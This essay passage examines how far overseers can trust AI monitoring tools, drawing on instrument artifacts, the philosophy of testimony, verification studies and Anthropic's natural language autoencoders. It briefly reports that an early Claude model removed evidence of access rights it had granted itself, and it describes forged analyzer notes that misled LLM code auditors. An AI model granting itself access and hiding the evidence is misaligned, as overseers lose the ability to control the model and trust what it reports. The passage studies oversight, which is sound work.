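This check begins with pictures that have already been selected, and the selection can also bring in features of the reference. Before aligning the molecules, software has to find them in a large, noisy field, often by looking for patches that resemble a template. *Structure from Noise* (2025) shows that when the field is pure noise, the patches the software picks carry the template's structure, so the later steps start from biased material. *Statistical Analysis of the Structure from Noise Phenomenon in Generalized Procrustes Problems*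 (November 2026) extended the mathematics to rotations and to flat projections of solid objects, which are closer to what microscopists deal with. It is still hard to fully separate the features that come from the reference from those that come from the data, because the steps of the calculation affect one another.

An overseer can make the same mistake with text. Suppose an AI tool searches a hundred thousand transcripts for the hundred passages that most resemble scheming, and another summarises what those passages have in common. The summary will describe something like scheming whether or not any model schemed. The overseer could find out how much of the summary comes from the search by running the same search on transcripts from a model known to be harmless.

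### The ring around a black hole

The Event Horizon Telescope is a set of radio telescopes that together act as one dish nearly as wide as the Earth. In April 2017 it observed the centre of the galaxy M87, where astronomers expected to find a black hole. Each pair of telescopes measures one of the waves that make up the image. Seven of the telescopes could observe M87, which gives at most 21 pairs at any moment. As the Earth turns, the pairs measure other waves, but most remain unmeasured.

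The Event Horizon Telescope Collaboration (2019) states in *First M87 Event Horizon Telescope Results. IV* that making an image from such data always requires assumptions beyond the measurements, such as that brightness can't be negative and that the source fits inside a limited patch of sky. The second assumption can create false structure if someone draws the patch wrongly. Imaging software can also favour smooth images or images with few bright points.

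The astronomers did have some quantities that were immune to one kind of error. Each telescope adds an unknown error to the phase of every wave it helps to measure. The combined error is e₁ − e₂ for telescopes 1 and 2, e₂ − e₃ for 2 and 3, and e₃ − e₁ for 3 and 1. These add up to zero, so the sum of the three phases around a triangle of telescopes doesn't depend on the telescopes' own errors. An image that disagrees with such sums is wrong, however large those errors were.

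To choose among the images that fit, the collaboration worked in two stages. First, four teams each made an image without contact with the others. Some used CLEAN, a method from the 1970s that builds up an image from points of light, and others used newer methods that search for an image that both fits the data and has properties such as smoothness. All four teams got a ring. In the second stage, which relied less on expert judgement, the collaboration made synthetic data from known images, ran three sets of imaging software on the data with a large range of settings, and kept the settings that recovered the known images best. It then applied those settings to M87 and again found a ring, about 40 microarcseconds across and brighter in the south, on all four nights of observation.

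Keeping the teams apart stopped them from copying one another, but they could all still have expected a ring, since physicists had predicted one. The synthetic data protected better against this shared expectation because some of the known images, including a filled disc and a pair of separate blobs, had no ring. Settings that turned everything into a ring would therefore have scored badly.

Skaer could put his platelets under a second kind of microscope, but the astronomers had no second instrument that could resolve anything so small. Doboszewski and Elder (2024), in *Robustness and the Event Horizon Telescope*, compare the task to seeing an orange on the Moon. They argue that the case for the image rests on robustness across methods of analysis, and that this is a reasonable substitute when nobody can repeat the experiment with different equipment. The substitute is partial because every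 team used the same recordings, so a fault in those would have affected all of them. Doboszewski and Elder point out that the collaboration blurred its sharper images to match the coarser detail of CLEAN. It gave up detail so that it could make a claim all its methods supported.

The astronomers could do this because their priors were explicit, so they could turn smoothness up or down and see which features changed. In the two-pixel example, the total is 10 under every prior that fits the data, but the contrast between the pixels depends entirely on the prior. The ring was more like the total, in that it depended less on the prior.

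### When training supplies the prior

An MRI scanner also measures waves, and it can finish sooner by leaving some out. Engineers used to fill the gaps with rules they could write down, such as a preference for smooth images. A neural network instead learns what usually belongs in the gaps from pairs of full and shortened scans. The results can look excellent, but the network has no smoothness setting that someone could adjust to see which parts of the image depend on it.

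Vegard Antun and colleagues gave an early warning in *On instabilities of deep learning in image reconstruction* (2019; final version 2020). They searched for the tiny changes to a scan that would do the most damage and found some that were barely visible but produced severe artifacts in the reconstructed image. Small real structures, such as a tumour, could disappear. Some networks even did worse when given more measurements than they had trained on, although more data should help. A scanner's ordinary noise would rarely match the worst possible change, so the first result doesn't show how often such artifacts occur in practice.

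False anatomy also appeared when no one was looking for damaging changes. In the 2020 fastMRI challenge, teams competed to reconstruct brain scans from a fraction of the usual measurements, and radiologists found structures in some entries that weren't in the patients. *Triggering hallucinations in model-based MRI reconstruction via adversarial perturbations* (2026) reprints published reconstruction errors. In one image, a network added an extra fold to a brain, and in another it removed the signs of a torn cartilage in a knee.

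These errors are more dangerous than older ones because they look like anatomy. *sFRC for assessing hallucinations in medical image restoration* (2026) contrasts them with the cartoonish patches that earlier methods left, which medical staff could often recognise as faults of the image. A network trained to produce realistic images makes its errors look realistic too, so their appearance no longer warns the reader.

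Iagaru and colleagues point out that standard quality scores are a poor way to find such errors because the false details are often small. In an image 256 pixels square, a false lesion five pixels square covers 25 of the 65,536 pixels, or 0.04%, and hardly affects a score averaged over the whole image. The sFRC method instead slides a small window over the restored image and a reference image, and compares the two within each window. This works in a laboratory that has a full scan for reference, but a hospital that shortened the scan to save time doesn't have one.

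Iagaru and colleagues also cite a clinical study of Deep Resolve Boost, a commercial product that uses a neural network to improve shortened MRI scans. Image quality was good or fair in 94.5% of cases, yet 84.8% of the shortened sequences contained new artifacts. In two patients, artifacts in the temporal lobes could have been mistaken for disease, but other scans from the same examinations confirmed that nothing was there. The 84.8% covers artifacts of every sort, not just invented lesions, and some may be due to the shorter scan rather than the network. Still, a high quality rating didn't mean that an image was free of false detail.

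For cases with no reference image, Iagaru and colleagues calculate how large a hallucination could be. Their algorithm searches a collection of realistic images for pairs that look as different as possible but would give the scanner nearly the same measurements. The largest such difference is a limit on the false details that any method can introduce, if its images are realistic and fit the data. They tested their approach on handwritten digits, MRI scans and satellite pictures.

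The weak point is the collection, because if it contains no brain with a certain rare tumour, the search can't find the pair that differs by that tumour, and the limit comes out too low. *Hallucinations in medical devices* (2025) notes that even a large medical dataset may lack rare abnormalities. Doctors also most need the scan to be right when a patient has one of these abnormalities.

A common alternative is to run a generative model many times on the same measurements and distrust the parts of the image that vary. This helps if the model's prior is wide enough. But a model trained only on scenes near (9, 1) will split every total of 10 into roughly 9 and 1, so its images will vary little and seem reliable even when the true scene is different. Iagaru and colleagues warn that scores based on this variation can hide hallucinations for this reason.

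Researchers in 2026 can provoke hallucinations, measure them against a reference and sometimes limit their size, but they can't get rid of them. The basic reason, according to *Hallucinations in medical devices*, is that a prior can help a person read an image but can't add information about the patient. A hospital can instead take more measurements or keep the unprocessed image available. Radiologists can already switch off some kinds of smoothing when they think it has blurred a lesion.

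Laboratories still use learned methods. In *The evolution of AI from image interpretation toward scientific inference*, Toulkeridou, Li and colleagues (2026) found 735 papers from 2025 on machine learning and electron microscopy of nanoparticles, and they describe deep learning as routine in that work. They add that verified answers are scarce at the atomic scale, so researchers often train the networks on simulated images. The Event Horizon Telescope astronomers used simulated data to choose among methods they understood, whereas these networks learn much of what they know from simulations, so an error in the simulated physics can become part of the instrument.

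### Useful features that aren't there

Some of what a network adds is useful. The philosopher Cameron Buckner discusses this, starting with images that fool classifiers. In a well-known example, a change too small for people to notice made a network label a panda as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence. A 2019 study found that networks trained only on images altered to fool other networks did well on ordinary photographs. The patterns that people couldn't see were therefore useful for telling real objects apart, and were not just random noise from the training pictures, as researchers had first assumed.

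Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, argues that these patterns need not be real features of the objects, because a pattern can also be a useful artifact, which is neither signal nor noise. A lens flare in a photograph helps to show where the sun was, but its glowing discs were not in the scene. The Gibbs phenomenon is a mathematical example. When engineers add up smooth waves to imitate a sudden jump, the sum overshoots beside the jump, and adding more waves makes the overshoot narrower without removing it. The overshoot accurately marks the place of the jump, but its height is not the height of the signal.

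Buckner gives the example of cycling through a forest in Germany, where sunlight flickering through the trees gave him migraines. During his time there, the jagged shimmer in his vision was a perfect sign that he was riding through that forest in the sun, but it wasn't a feature of the forest.

Accurate predictions alone can't show that an instrument, such as a probe for test awareness, responds to what it is named for.

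Buckner therefore asks researchers for a theory that sorts deep learning artifacts into kinds and traces each kind to its cause. A small precedent is the faint checkerboard pattern that early image generators left in their pictures. Researchers traced it to the way the network enlarged an image in overlapping steps, and could then reduce it. Knowing an artifact's cause also makes it easier to use agreement between methods as evidence. Buckner would like researchers to run different networks on the same data and see which features persist, but he admits that they first need to know which design choices to vary, the same difficulty that microbiologists had with osmium.

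Buckner also suggests intervening. Medicine that stops a migraine doesn't change the trees, but if changing a feature that a network has found in a protein changes how the protein folds, the feature is probably more than an artifact. Like Miller and Mikhalevich, he doesn't make intervention a strict requirement. He warns against dismissing a feature because people can't perceive it. Many birds see colours in one another's feathers that look dull to us, and those colours matter in mating.

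### Where does the inference happen?

A microscopist first looks at a slide and then decides that a dark spot is a granule. Žliobaitė (2025), in *AI in Science*, argues that learned instruments upset this order. On the traditional view, an instrument turns its input into a reading by a fixed rule based on physics, and scientists then interpret the reading. A learned instrument gets its rule from training data, so decisions that scientists used to make afterwards, such as which patterns matter and which are noise, are made before anyone sees a reading.

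Two consequences seem especially important for overseers. First, two instruments with the same name may measure different things because they were trained on different data. Second, a thermometer's user can usually say how far off it might be and draw conclusions accordingly, but with a learned instrument it is also uncertain whether the output measures the intended quantity at all. Žliobaitė thinks that tools for explaining a network's output don't remove this doubt, since highlighting the pixels behind an answer doesn't establish that the answer measures the right thing. The people who use such instruments often didn't build them and may never see the training data.

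The argument describes learned instruments well but overstates how much they differ from older ones. The black-hole image and the average of ten thousand frozen molecules both involve a great deal of inference, though neither needs a trained network. The important difference is that the astronomers could find the assumptions behind their image and change them one at a time, whereas a user of a trained network usually can't.

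The difference is opacity. Paul Humphreys, who defended instruments that reach beyond the senses, also introduced the standard account of opacity, which Boge restates in *The Influence of Artificial Intelligence on Scientific Knowledge*. On this account, a process is opaque to someone who doesn't know everything about it that bears on whether to believe its results. It is essentially opaque if that person couldn't know all of this. Boge and Paul Grünke add a third degree, fundamental opacity, for a process that nobody could know completely.

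By this standard, ordinary instruments are partly opaque too. Boge notes that even manufacturers only partly understand their own devices and otherwise rely on rules of thumb and experience. Combining parts from several makers can produce behavior that none of them foresaw. Physicists at particle accelerators keep measuring despite such uncertainties, which they continually reassess. If opacity ruled out observation, modern science would contain very little of it.

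Mitchell (2019), in *Instrumental Perspectivism*, concludes that people should judge AI by the norms they already apply to instruments. She compares AI to nuclear magnetic resonance, which chemists use to work out a protein's shape from the radio waves its atoms emit in a strong magnetic field. Nobody knows what it would be like to sense a protein this way, but chemists trust the results because they have a theory of how the machine works, repeated runs agree, and other kinds of instrument give matching structures.

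Mitchell is right about the norms, but trained instruments meet some of them better than others. Repeated runs prove little, as the mesosome showed, and other kinds of instrument aren't always available for comparison. Theory is the hardest to supply. A chemist can explain why a hydrogen atom in one place gives a slightly different signal from one in another, but for most networks we have no comparable explanation of why a certain input leads to a certain output.

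Boge points out that people may not know how a complicated device or simulation reaches its result, and that with a trained network they also may not know what it has learned from the data. Size is only part of the reason, since it can be unclear what the parts of even a small network are doing.

That question can sometimes be answered. In a 2018 study that Boge describes, physicists trained a network to tell collisions that produced new particles from collisions that produced familiar ones. They suspected that it had computed the masses of short-lived particles, as a physicist would. To find out, they adjusted the data so that those masses no longer differed between the two groups, and the network could no longer tell the groups apart. They had learned what the network depended on without following its calculations. An overseer could have someone test Heidari and colleagues' probe in the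 same way, by rewriting real chats and benchmark questions to match in subject and style, then checking whether the probe's scores still separate them.

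## When does relying on an AI tool become taking its word?

Most overseers will never run a test like that. At best they will hear that someone else did, and then read the probe's scores the way people read a thermometer. Reading a natural language autoencoder's paragraph feels different, because it is in English and looks like a statement. Philosophers usually distinguish belief based on an instrument from belief based on a speaker, with different conditions for when each is reasonable.

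### A gauge and a speaker

*Taking It Not at Face Value* (Iizuka 2024) explains the conditions Ernest Sosa gave in 2006 for justifiably relying on an instrument. A person who believes a thermometer is justified only if it is reliable in that situation and the person has some ground for assuming so. The ground can be a history of good readings, or other people's assurance that this is a good way to find out the temperature. So even ordinary reliance on instruments often depends on testimony, which is what other people tell us, though it doesn't require anyone to suppose that the thermometer itself believes anything.

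Relying on a speaker involves more. Some philosophers hold that people can testify only to what they believe, others that they must intend to inform, and Sanford Goldberg emphasises responsibility. If a friend names the wrong president, we can ask where the answer came from and blame the friend for carelessness. *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence* (Duede, 2022) adopts Goldberg's account of experts. On this account, a listener may believe an expert's claim if it came from the kind of reasoning that counts as expert judgement in that field, unless there is reason not to.

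Iizuka thinks that whether the user takes a source's output at face value matters more than what the source is. Critics of Sosa had objected that no clock is perfectly accurate, so on his account nobody could learn the time from one. Iizuka replies that someone who sees a clock showing 1:55:06 believes only that it is about five to two. We interpret a gauge's reading, whereas we usually just accept what a speaker tells us. But we can interpret words too. For example, when a feverish patient reports insects on the wall, a doctor can learn about the fever from the report without believing the insects are there.

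An overseer who sees "a reward-model scoring example" in an NLA's text and concludes that the model thought it was being scored is taking the text at face value. Anthropic used such text more like a gauge reading when it counted how often these phrases appeared in tests and in real conversations. Those counts could be informative even if many of the phrases were wrong.

Iizuka also shows that an unreliable source can be useful to someone who is good at rejecting its errors. Let *a* be the share of a tool's outputs that are true, and *b* the chance that the user judges an output correctly. An accepted output is then true with probability *ab* / (*ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)). If *a* is 60% and *b* is 90%, this probability is 93%. If *b* is 50%, it is 60%, and the user might as well have accepted everything. A reader who has the transcript may well judge an AI summary of it correctly nine times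 in ten. A reader judging a claim about what a model recognised but never wrote down may have only the claim's plausibility to go on, so *b* could be close to 50%. Iizuka adds that nobody yet knows how well people's ability to spot human falsehoods works on AI.

### Duede's eliminations

Duede has no doubt that scientists can be justified in relying on deep learning, the training of large neural networks. But he argues that the familiar explanations of what justifies them all fail.

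The simplest reason to rely on an AI tool is its track record. Deep learning's general successes are poor evidence, since nobody has counted the failed attempts. To test a particular network, researchers hold back some of their data during training and then measure the network's accuracy on that data. High accuracy is a reason to expect similar results on more data of the same kind. But networks that do equally well on the held-back data can behave very differently in use, and in many fields extreme cases are much more common than a bell curve would suggest. Because nobody can see what rule the network has learned, nobody can predict which of those cases it will get wrong.

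Duede concludes that track record alone can't justify reliance. That seems too strong for a network that handles the same kinds of cases year after year, such as a spam filter, but the conclusion does hold for most of what overseers do. For example, Heidari and colleagues tested their probe on benchmark questions and ordinary chats, and an overseer may want to use it on a long hacking exercise that resembles neither.

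Scientists also rely on instruments without a long track record, so Duede asks whether a network could be such an instrument. Some instruments work by a physical process. In a Geiger counter, a particle of radiation passing through a gas knocks an electron loose, that electron knocks loose others, and the device registers the cascade. People can rely on such a process without understanding it, once they have found the conditions under which the instrument works. Alchemists, for example, tested acids with litmus centuries before anyone knew about pH. A network runs on a physical computer, but Duede points out that its output depends on the mathematical function it has learned, and someone with enough time could calculate that output on paper.

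Other instruments carry out a procedure based on theory. A computer simulation of a double pendulum takes more steps than anyone could check, but people know the equations, the method of approximation and the conditions under which the method is sound. In a trained network, people know the arithmetic, which passes weighted sums from layer to layer, but not what principles the arithmetic implements or where those principles stop applying. Interpretability research might supply this knowledge. When Duede wrote, interpretability methods mostly explained how a network responded to particular inputs. Researchers have since built more ambitious tools, including sparse autoencoders and NLAs, but these are also trained networks, so the same question arises about them.

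The remaining possibility is that we can trust a network as we trust an expert. Suppose a mathematician tells a physicist that a theorem is true. The physicist can't follow the proof, but knows that the mathematician is well regarded and that other mathematicians have reviewed it. Duede accepts these as reasons for belief, but only because someone has examined the proof itself. He grants for the sake of argument that networks have reasons for their outputs, but nobody can examine those reasons, so we can't trust a network on the same basis.

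This last elimination has weakened since 2022, because language models now print reasons. If a judge model marks a transcript as deceptive and quotes the message containing the lie, an overseer can look up the message. The quotation is a good reason for the verdict even if something else in the network produced the verdict. An overseer has nothing comparable to look up for an NLA's phrase about a scoring example, so Duede's argument applies there in full.

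Duede proposed that reliance on deep learning belongs to a new category, and that it is justified by studying trained networks with the methods of observation and experiment that scientists use on nature. He considered these methods promising but not yet robust. The physicists did this sort of work when they evened out the particle masses in their data to see whether their network could still sort collisions.

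The category may not be new, because people also learned to use litmus and telescopes by experiment. Duede answers in a footnote that experiments calibrate physical instruments, whereas a network is a mathematical function. A better answer would be that test results generalise less for networks. Mercury expands in much the same way at 20 degrees as at 30, so we can test a thermometer at a few temperatures and infer how it will behave at those in between, but no known law connects a large network's behaviour on one prompt with its behaviour on the next.

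### Can a machine testify?

Éloïse Boisseau rejects some philosophers' inference that people may trust opaque AI systems because patients already trust doctors whose reasoning they can't follow. Her article *Expertise, opacity, and trust in AI systems* (2026), which PhilPeople summarises, disputes that experts and AI systems are both "black boxes" that deserve the same blind trust. In *Experts in paper, carbon and silicon*, she also objects to describing such systems as "making decisions" or "issuing diagnoses".

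Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, reply that the analogy is meant to show that AI can be a source of authority and trust, not to prove that it is an expert. They add that one system might be both an instrument and an expert. Boisseau seems right about opacity. A doctor's reasoning is opaque to the patient but not to other doctors, who can criticise it, while a large network's workings are mostly opaque to everyone. Majszak and Sartori's more modest claim can still hold, because there may be other good grounds for relying on a source.

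*Of Opaque Oracles* uses AlphaFold2, a network that predicts the shapes of proteins, as an example of scientists relying on an opaque system without trusting it as they would a colleague. But biologists can check its predictions against structures measured in a laboratory, and overseers have no such measurements of what a model recognised but did not report. *Experts or Authorities?* argues that AI systems cannot be experts because expertise requires understanding, but allows that a person who has properly mastered such a system can, together with it, count as an expert.

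Robert Sparrow and Gene Flenady (2025) go further than Boisseau, arguing in *The Testimony Gap* that machines can't testify at all. They start from the philosopher Robert Brandom's view that people who assert something commit themselves to giving others reasons for it and acting consistently with it. A two-year-old who announces that the house is on fire but makes no move to leave hasn't really made the claim. Most writers on the subject agree that nobody can hold a machine responsible for what it does. If so, nobody can hold it responsible for an assertion either, and its output isn't testimony. On this view, the output is worthless as evidence unless a human being vouches for it.

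Brandom gives the example of a parrot that squawks "That is red!" whenever it sees something red. He says that the parrot functions "at most as a measuring instrument", but he grants that someone who knows how reliable it is may infer from the squawk that something red is nearby. Sparrow and Flenady can accept this, because that person then vouches for the parrot. They don't require the person to understand how a machine works, and a record of watching it perform well may be enough. But someone who, when challenged, can say only that the machine produced the result has offered an excuse, not a justification.

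The view that machines are not speakers depends on responsibility being the right test. Iizuka reports a rival view from Billy Wheeler, who counts anything that can deceive or withhold information as the situation requires as a testifier. Iizuka doubted that chatbots like ChatGPT could do this, but that doubt seems outdated now that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview has removed evidence of access rights it had given itself. Some models may already be speakers by Wheeler's test, but that is little reason to believe them, since untruthful models can pass it too.

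Sparrow and Flenady's argument is most useful for identifying whose word an overseer is taking. An outside overseer who reads an NLA finding in a system card relies on Anthropic's testimony that the tool works, and Anthropic, unlike the tool, can answer for that testimony.

### Replacing one's own reasons, or adding to them

Someone who consults a good source must still decide what to do with their own opinion. Linda Zagzebski argues that when people recognise an authority, its judgement should replace their own reasons. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, calls this view preemptionism and considers whether it applies to AI systems that outperform their users. The main argument for it is that if the authority is right more often, mixing in one's own judgement will only lower accuracy.

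Suppose a tool is right 95% of the time about whether a transcript contains a lie, an overseer is right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. They will disagree on 32% of transcripts, and the tool will be right in 89% of those cases, so an overseer who often overrules it will make more mistakes. This partly supports Zagzebski. But when the two agree, they have a 98% chance of being right. The overseer's opinion therefore affects how confident to be, even though it hardly ever changes which answer to accept, and disagreements show which transcripts are most worth a second look. An overseer who ignored their own opinion would be 95% confident about every transcript.

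Lange defends a view of this second kind, on which the AI's output is one reason among others. He thinks the usual objections to preemptionism are stronger for AI than for human authorities. An authority can overlook something the user knows, and users of a successful but opaque system may assume that it has already considered their reasons. Human experts can reveal their mistakes by hesitating or contradicting themselves, but an AI's mistakes often come without such signs. A doctor who adopts an AI's diagnosis without knowing which features of the scan mattered, and who sets aside all other reasoning, has no grounds for the diagnosis. Professionals who do this for long enough may also lose the skill to notice mistakes.

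His rule is to defer to a proven system by default, but to hold back in four situations:

- the question lies outside the area where people have validated the system;
- there is evidence of bias or recurring errors;
- a comparably reliable person or system disagrees;
- the user has evidence that the system probably didn't consider.

Outside these situations the user defers, so in most cases the rule gives the same result as preemptionism. But unlike preemptionism, it requires the user to watch for exceptions, which takes some knowledge that didn't come from the tool. Lange expects few current systems to qualify for default deference, though some medical imaging systems come close. An NLA would not qualify when the question is how a model privately interpreted a conversation, because nobody has validated it on many cases of that kind with known answers and it has a record of inventing details,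 such as the white jacket.

### Proofs that a small program can check

Duede's physicist had to ask about the mathematician's reputation. If the mathematician had written the proof in a formal language, the physicist could have run it through a proof checker such as Lean, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. Checking a proof this way is easier than finding one. It also makes no difference whether the author is a famous mathematician, a student or a language model, because a sound checker rejects any false step, even if the author is careless or dishonest.

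Overseers still have to trust the checker, but they no longer have to trust the AI. The part of the checker that applies the rules can be small enough for experts to read in full, and the rules are ordinary logic. In Duede's terms, the checker is an instrument based on theory, and it meets the conditions that trained networks fail. Overseers can therefore check the AI's result even if they can't see how the AI produced it.

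People can prove things about software in the same way. This is called formal verification, and it used to be slow. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. In October 2026 Anthropic announced, in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries in a project with Anthropic's partner Theorem. In some cases Claude first had to fix bugs it had found.

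A model might prove, for example, that a program can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. The proof would usually cover far more inputs than anyone could test one by one, but it wouldn't apply to larger inputs or show that the program gives correct answers.

A proof covers only what someone has formally specified. Suppose the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets that specification, and the checker will rightly accept a proof that it does. The specification should also have required the output to contain the same items as the input. So an overseer can skip the proof but has to read the statement it proves. If an AI wrote that statement too, and nobody reads it, the overseer is taking the AI's word for what has been proved.

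Many of an overseer's questions can't be answered this way. For example, nobody yet knows how to write "the model took the conversation for a test" as a formal statement about activations, so a checker can't verify it.

### Source passages or AI explanations

For claims in ordinary language, the nearest thing to a proof checker is a person comparing the claim with its source. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested what helps people do this. They had a language model extract 15 facts, such as where a study took place and what it found, from three news articles about threatened animals, then replaced some answers with plausible false ones, so that on average 30% were wrong. They asked 162 members of the public to mark each answer as correct or incorrect.

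Each participant got one of three kinds of help. One group had the full article. Another had the three passages that shared the most relevant words with the answer, selected by a standard search formula. The third had an explanation written by a language model and could not see the article. The table gives the averages that Irons and colleagues report, except for the last two rows, which follow from the others if exactly 30% of the answers were wrong.

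| | Full article | Three passages | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per correct judgement | 45.8 | 33.0 | 25.4 |
| Judgements that were correct | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Trust in the AI that gave the answers (1 to 7) | 4.1 | 4.3 | 5.4 |
| Wrong answers caught | about 74% | about 81% | about 40% |
| Accepted answers that were wrong | about 11% | about 9% | about 21% |

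Overall accuracy differed only slightly between the groups, and not significantly, but they made very different kinds of mistakes. People with AI explanations accepted nearly every correct answer and most of the wrong ones. People with passages caught the most errors but also rejected more correct answers, perhaps because three passages didn't always contain enough to confirm them. All three groups were about equally confident. An overseer looking for rare misconduct needs to catch wrong answers, so the overall score would badly mislead them.

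One part of the experiment's design put explanations at a disadvantage. Irons and colleagues told participants that a different AI would check each answer and explain whether it was correct, but they prompted the model to justify the answer it was given. It sometimes explained why a false answer was wrong anyway, but participants were mostly reading one-sided arguments that they believed were checks. Even-handed explanations might do less harm. Overseers often get one-sided explanations too, though, because a judge model's explanation of its own verdict is also an argument for that verdict.

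In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) let people have both the explanation and the evidence. Each of the 208 participants saw eight claims from fact-checking websites, with an AI's verdict of true or false and its level of certainty. Half the verdicts were wrong. One group also got an explanation of the verdict, another got an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, and a third got no explanation. Everyone could click to open two evidence documents. They then chose whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research.

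Participants used 73% of the correct verdicts and 36% of the wrong ones, and the type of explanation made no significant difference. Nearly everyone looked at some evidence, and 64% opened both documents for every claim. In earlier studies, where the evidence was behind links to other websites, people clicked only 10% to 28% of the time. Explanations reduced the share of people who opened every document, from 83% without them to 55% and 57% in the two groups that had them.

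The tasks differed too much for a direct comparison, and Warren and colleagues gave their participants an easy way to decline. But the results are consistent if an explanation does the most harm when it replaces the source. An overseer's tool could easily print the relevant messages from a transcript next to its summary. An NLA has no readable source to print, so its user is always in the same position as Irons and colleagues' third group.

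### AI auditors and false assurances

Increasingly, another AI reads a tool's output. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, studied language models that look for security flaws in computer code with the help of notes from an ordinary analysis program. They used pairs of functions, one with a known flaw and one in which a programmer had fixed it. For some flawed functions, they forged a note claiming that the missing safety check was there. In one case, they wrote that line 12 checked a number, which it did not. For some repaired functions, they forged a warning that the new check was missing. The model could refute either kind of note by reading the code.

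A model called deepseek-chat recognised 75% of the flawed functions when given true notes about the same operations, but only 64% when given false assurances. False alarms instead improved its accuracy on the repaired functions from 67% to 79%, because the model looked for the check that was supposedly missing and found it. It disputed false alarms in 80% of its answers but false assurances in only 28%.

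Liu and Gao then fixed their hypothesis in advance and tested seven more models. On average, false assurances again shifted verdicts toward "no flaw" more than false alarms shifted them toward "flawed", and they caused four of the seven models to miss significantly more flaws. The size of the effect varied, and neither kind of note affected one model that called nearly everything flawed.

Confirming that a check is absent may be harder than finding one that is present. To test this, Liu and Gao asked deepseek-chat directly whether each claim in the notes was true. It refuted 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false alarms. When it had to refute every false claim about a function, it did somewhat worse with assurances, so difficulty explains part of the gap. But mostly, the model could have caught the false assurances and hadn't checked them. People reading an AI summary can make the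 same mistake, because a report that all is well doesn't point them to a particular line to check.

Telling the auditor to be careful did not reliably help. Rewording the assurances as claims to verify raised accuracy on the flawed functions from 64% to 82% in the first sample, but on new functions the gain was small and could have been due to chance. Printing the line of code that contradicted a note made no difference. Checking the notes in a separate step worked better. A first call to the model checked every note against the code, and its list of failed notes went to the auditor. On 300 new pairs, this raised deepseek-chat's accuracy under false assurances from 54% to 66% without lowering it when the notes were true. A second model, qwen-plus, improved from 78% to 84%, which was not statistically significant.

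## How does a tool that puts a model's activations into words work?

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes an activation in words, and a second model then has to rebuild the activation from that text alone. This tests the description without anyone having to read the activation, which nobody can do. Liu and Gao's auditors didn't need such a test because they could refute a false note by reading the code it described. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic introduced the tool in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. "Unsupervised" means that the test doesn't need correct descriptions of activations, which nobody has.

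### From numbers to text and back

An NLA consists of two language models, both adapted from copies of the model under study. The first, the verbalizer, gets a fixed prompt to describe a vector, with a placeholder where the vector should go. A language model normally starts by turning each token of its input into a list of numbers. At the placeholder, the software replaces that list with the activation, multiplied by a constant. The verbalizer then writes four or five short passages, one token at a time.

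The second model, the reconstructor, receives only those passages, placed inside its own fixed prompt. It keeps the original model's layers up to the one the activation came from. A simple learned adjustment then turns its last activation into an estimate of the original activation. In their main tests, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a single layer about two-thirds of the way through the network, so the text covers only what the model represents at that layer.

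An unaltered copy of the model can't serve as the verbalizer, because it has never been given a late-layer activation in place of a word and writes nonsense when it is. The researchers therefore trained the verbalizer and the reconstructor on example analyses before the main training. They cut off ordinary texts at random points, recorded the activation at the last token, and had Claude Opus 4.5 write a short analysis of each text up to the cut. One text about a purge at the Korean court broke off at "the Annals of the Jos", and Claude's analysis noted that the name of the Joseon dynasty needed completing. The verbalizer learned to produce these analyses from the activations, and the reconstructor learned the reverse. The researchers gave Claude only the texts but asked it what a language model "must be 'thinking about'" at the cut, so the verbalizer first learned to describe a model's internal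 state from another model's guesses about it.

The verbalizer and reconstructor then train together. In the NLAs that Anthropic released for open models, the verbalizer writes several explanations of each activation, and the reconstructor tries to reconstruct the activation from each one. Explanations that lead to closer reconstructions earn higher rewards, and training makes the verbalizer more likely to write similar ones. The reconstructor also learns to make better guesses from whatever the verbalizer currently writes. A penalty discourages the verbalizer from drifting far from its initial style. Without the warm start, some early runs collapsed into garbled text even as the reconstructions improved, because the training goal doesn't require readable English.

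The usual score is the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

Here h is an activation, ĥ is its reconstruction, h̄ is the average of all the activations, and E means the average over many cases. The double bars give the length of the difference between two lists of numbers. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and always guessing the average activation scores 0.

Suppose activations had only two numbers, and the model produced (1, 0) in chats with real users and (0, 1) in tests, equally often. The average is (0.5, 0.5), and its squared distance from either activation is 0.5. The verbalizer writes "real user" for the first and "test" for the second, and the reconstructor turns these words into (0.7, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.7). Each reconstruction is off by 0.3 in both numbers, a squared distance of 0.18. The fraction of variance explained (FVE) is 1 − 0.18/0.5, or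 0.64.

The warm start typically gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. Joint training raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8, and each doubling of the training steps added roughly the same amount. The formula compares only lists of numbers, so an FVE of 0.7 doesn't mean that 70% of the statements are true.

Running an NLA also takes a lot of compute. It generates up to about 500 tokens for each activation, so when a transcript is longer than about ten thousand tokens, covering all of it is impractical and someone has to choose which parts to look at.

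### Replies in Russian and a wrong sum

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in other languages. In one conversation where the model replied in Russian, the NLA's text described the user as a Russian speaker even before the prompt's first plausible cue, the word "vodka". When the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne", the model still answered in Russian. They then counted mentions of languages in the NLA's text for five such conversations, each with a reply in a different language. The reply's language came up well before the reply began, while mentions of other foreign languages stayed near zero, so the tool wasn't naming foreign languages at random.

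This persistence made the researchers suspect faulty training data, and they found prompts that had been translated into English from another language but were paired with replies left in the original language. The training data exist independently of the NLA, so this is good evidence that the tool pointed the researchers in the right direction, but it doesn't confirm the NLA's whole account. A model trained on such pairs might respond to traces of translation in a prompt without representing anything about the user, and "a Russian speaker" might just be how the verbalizer naturally describes those traces.

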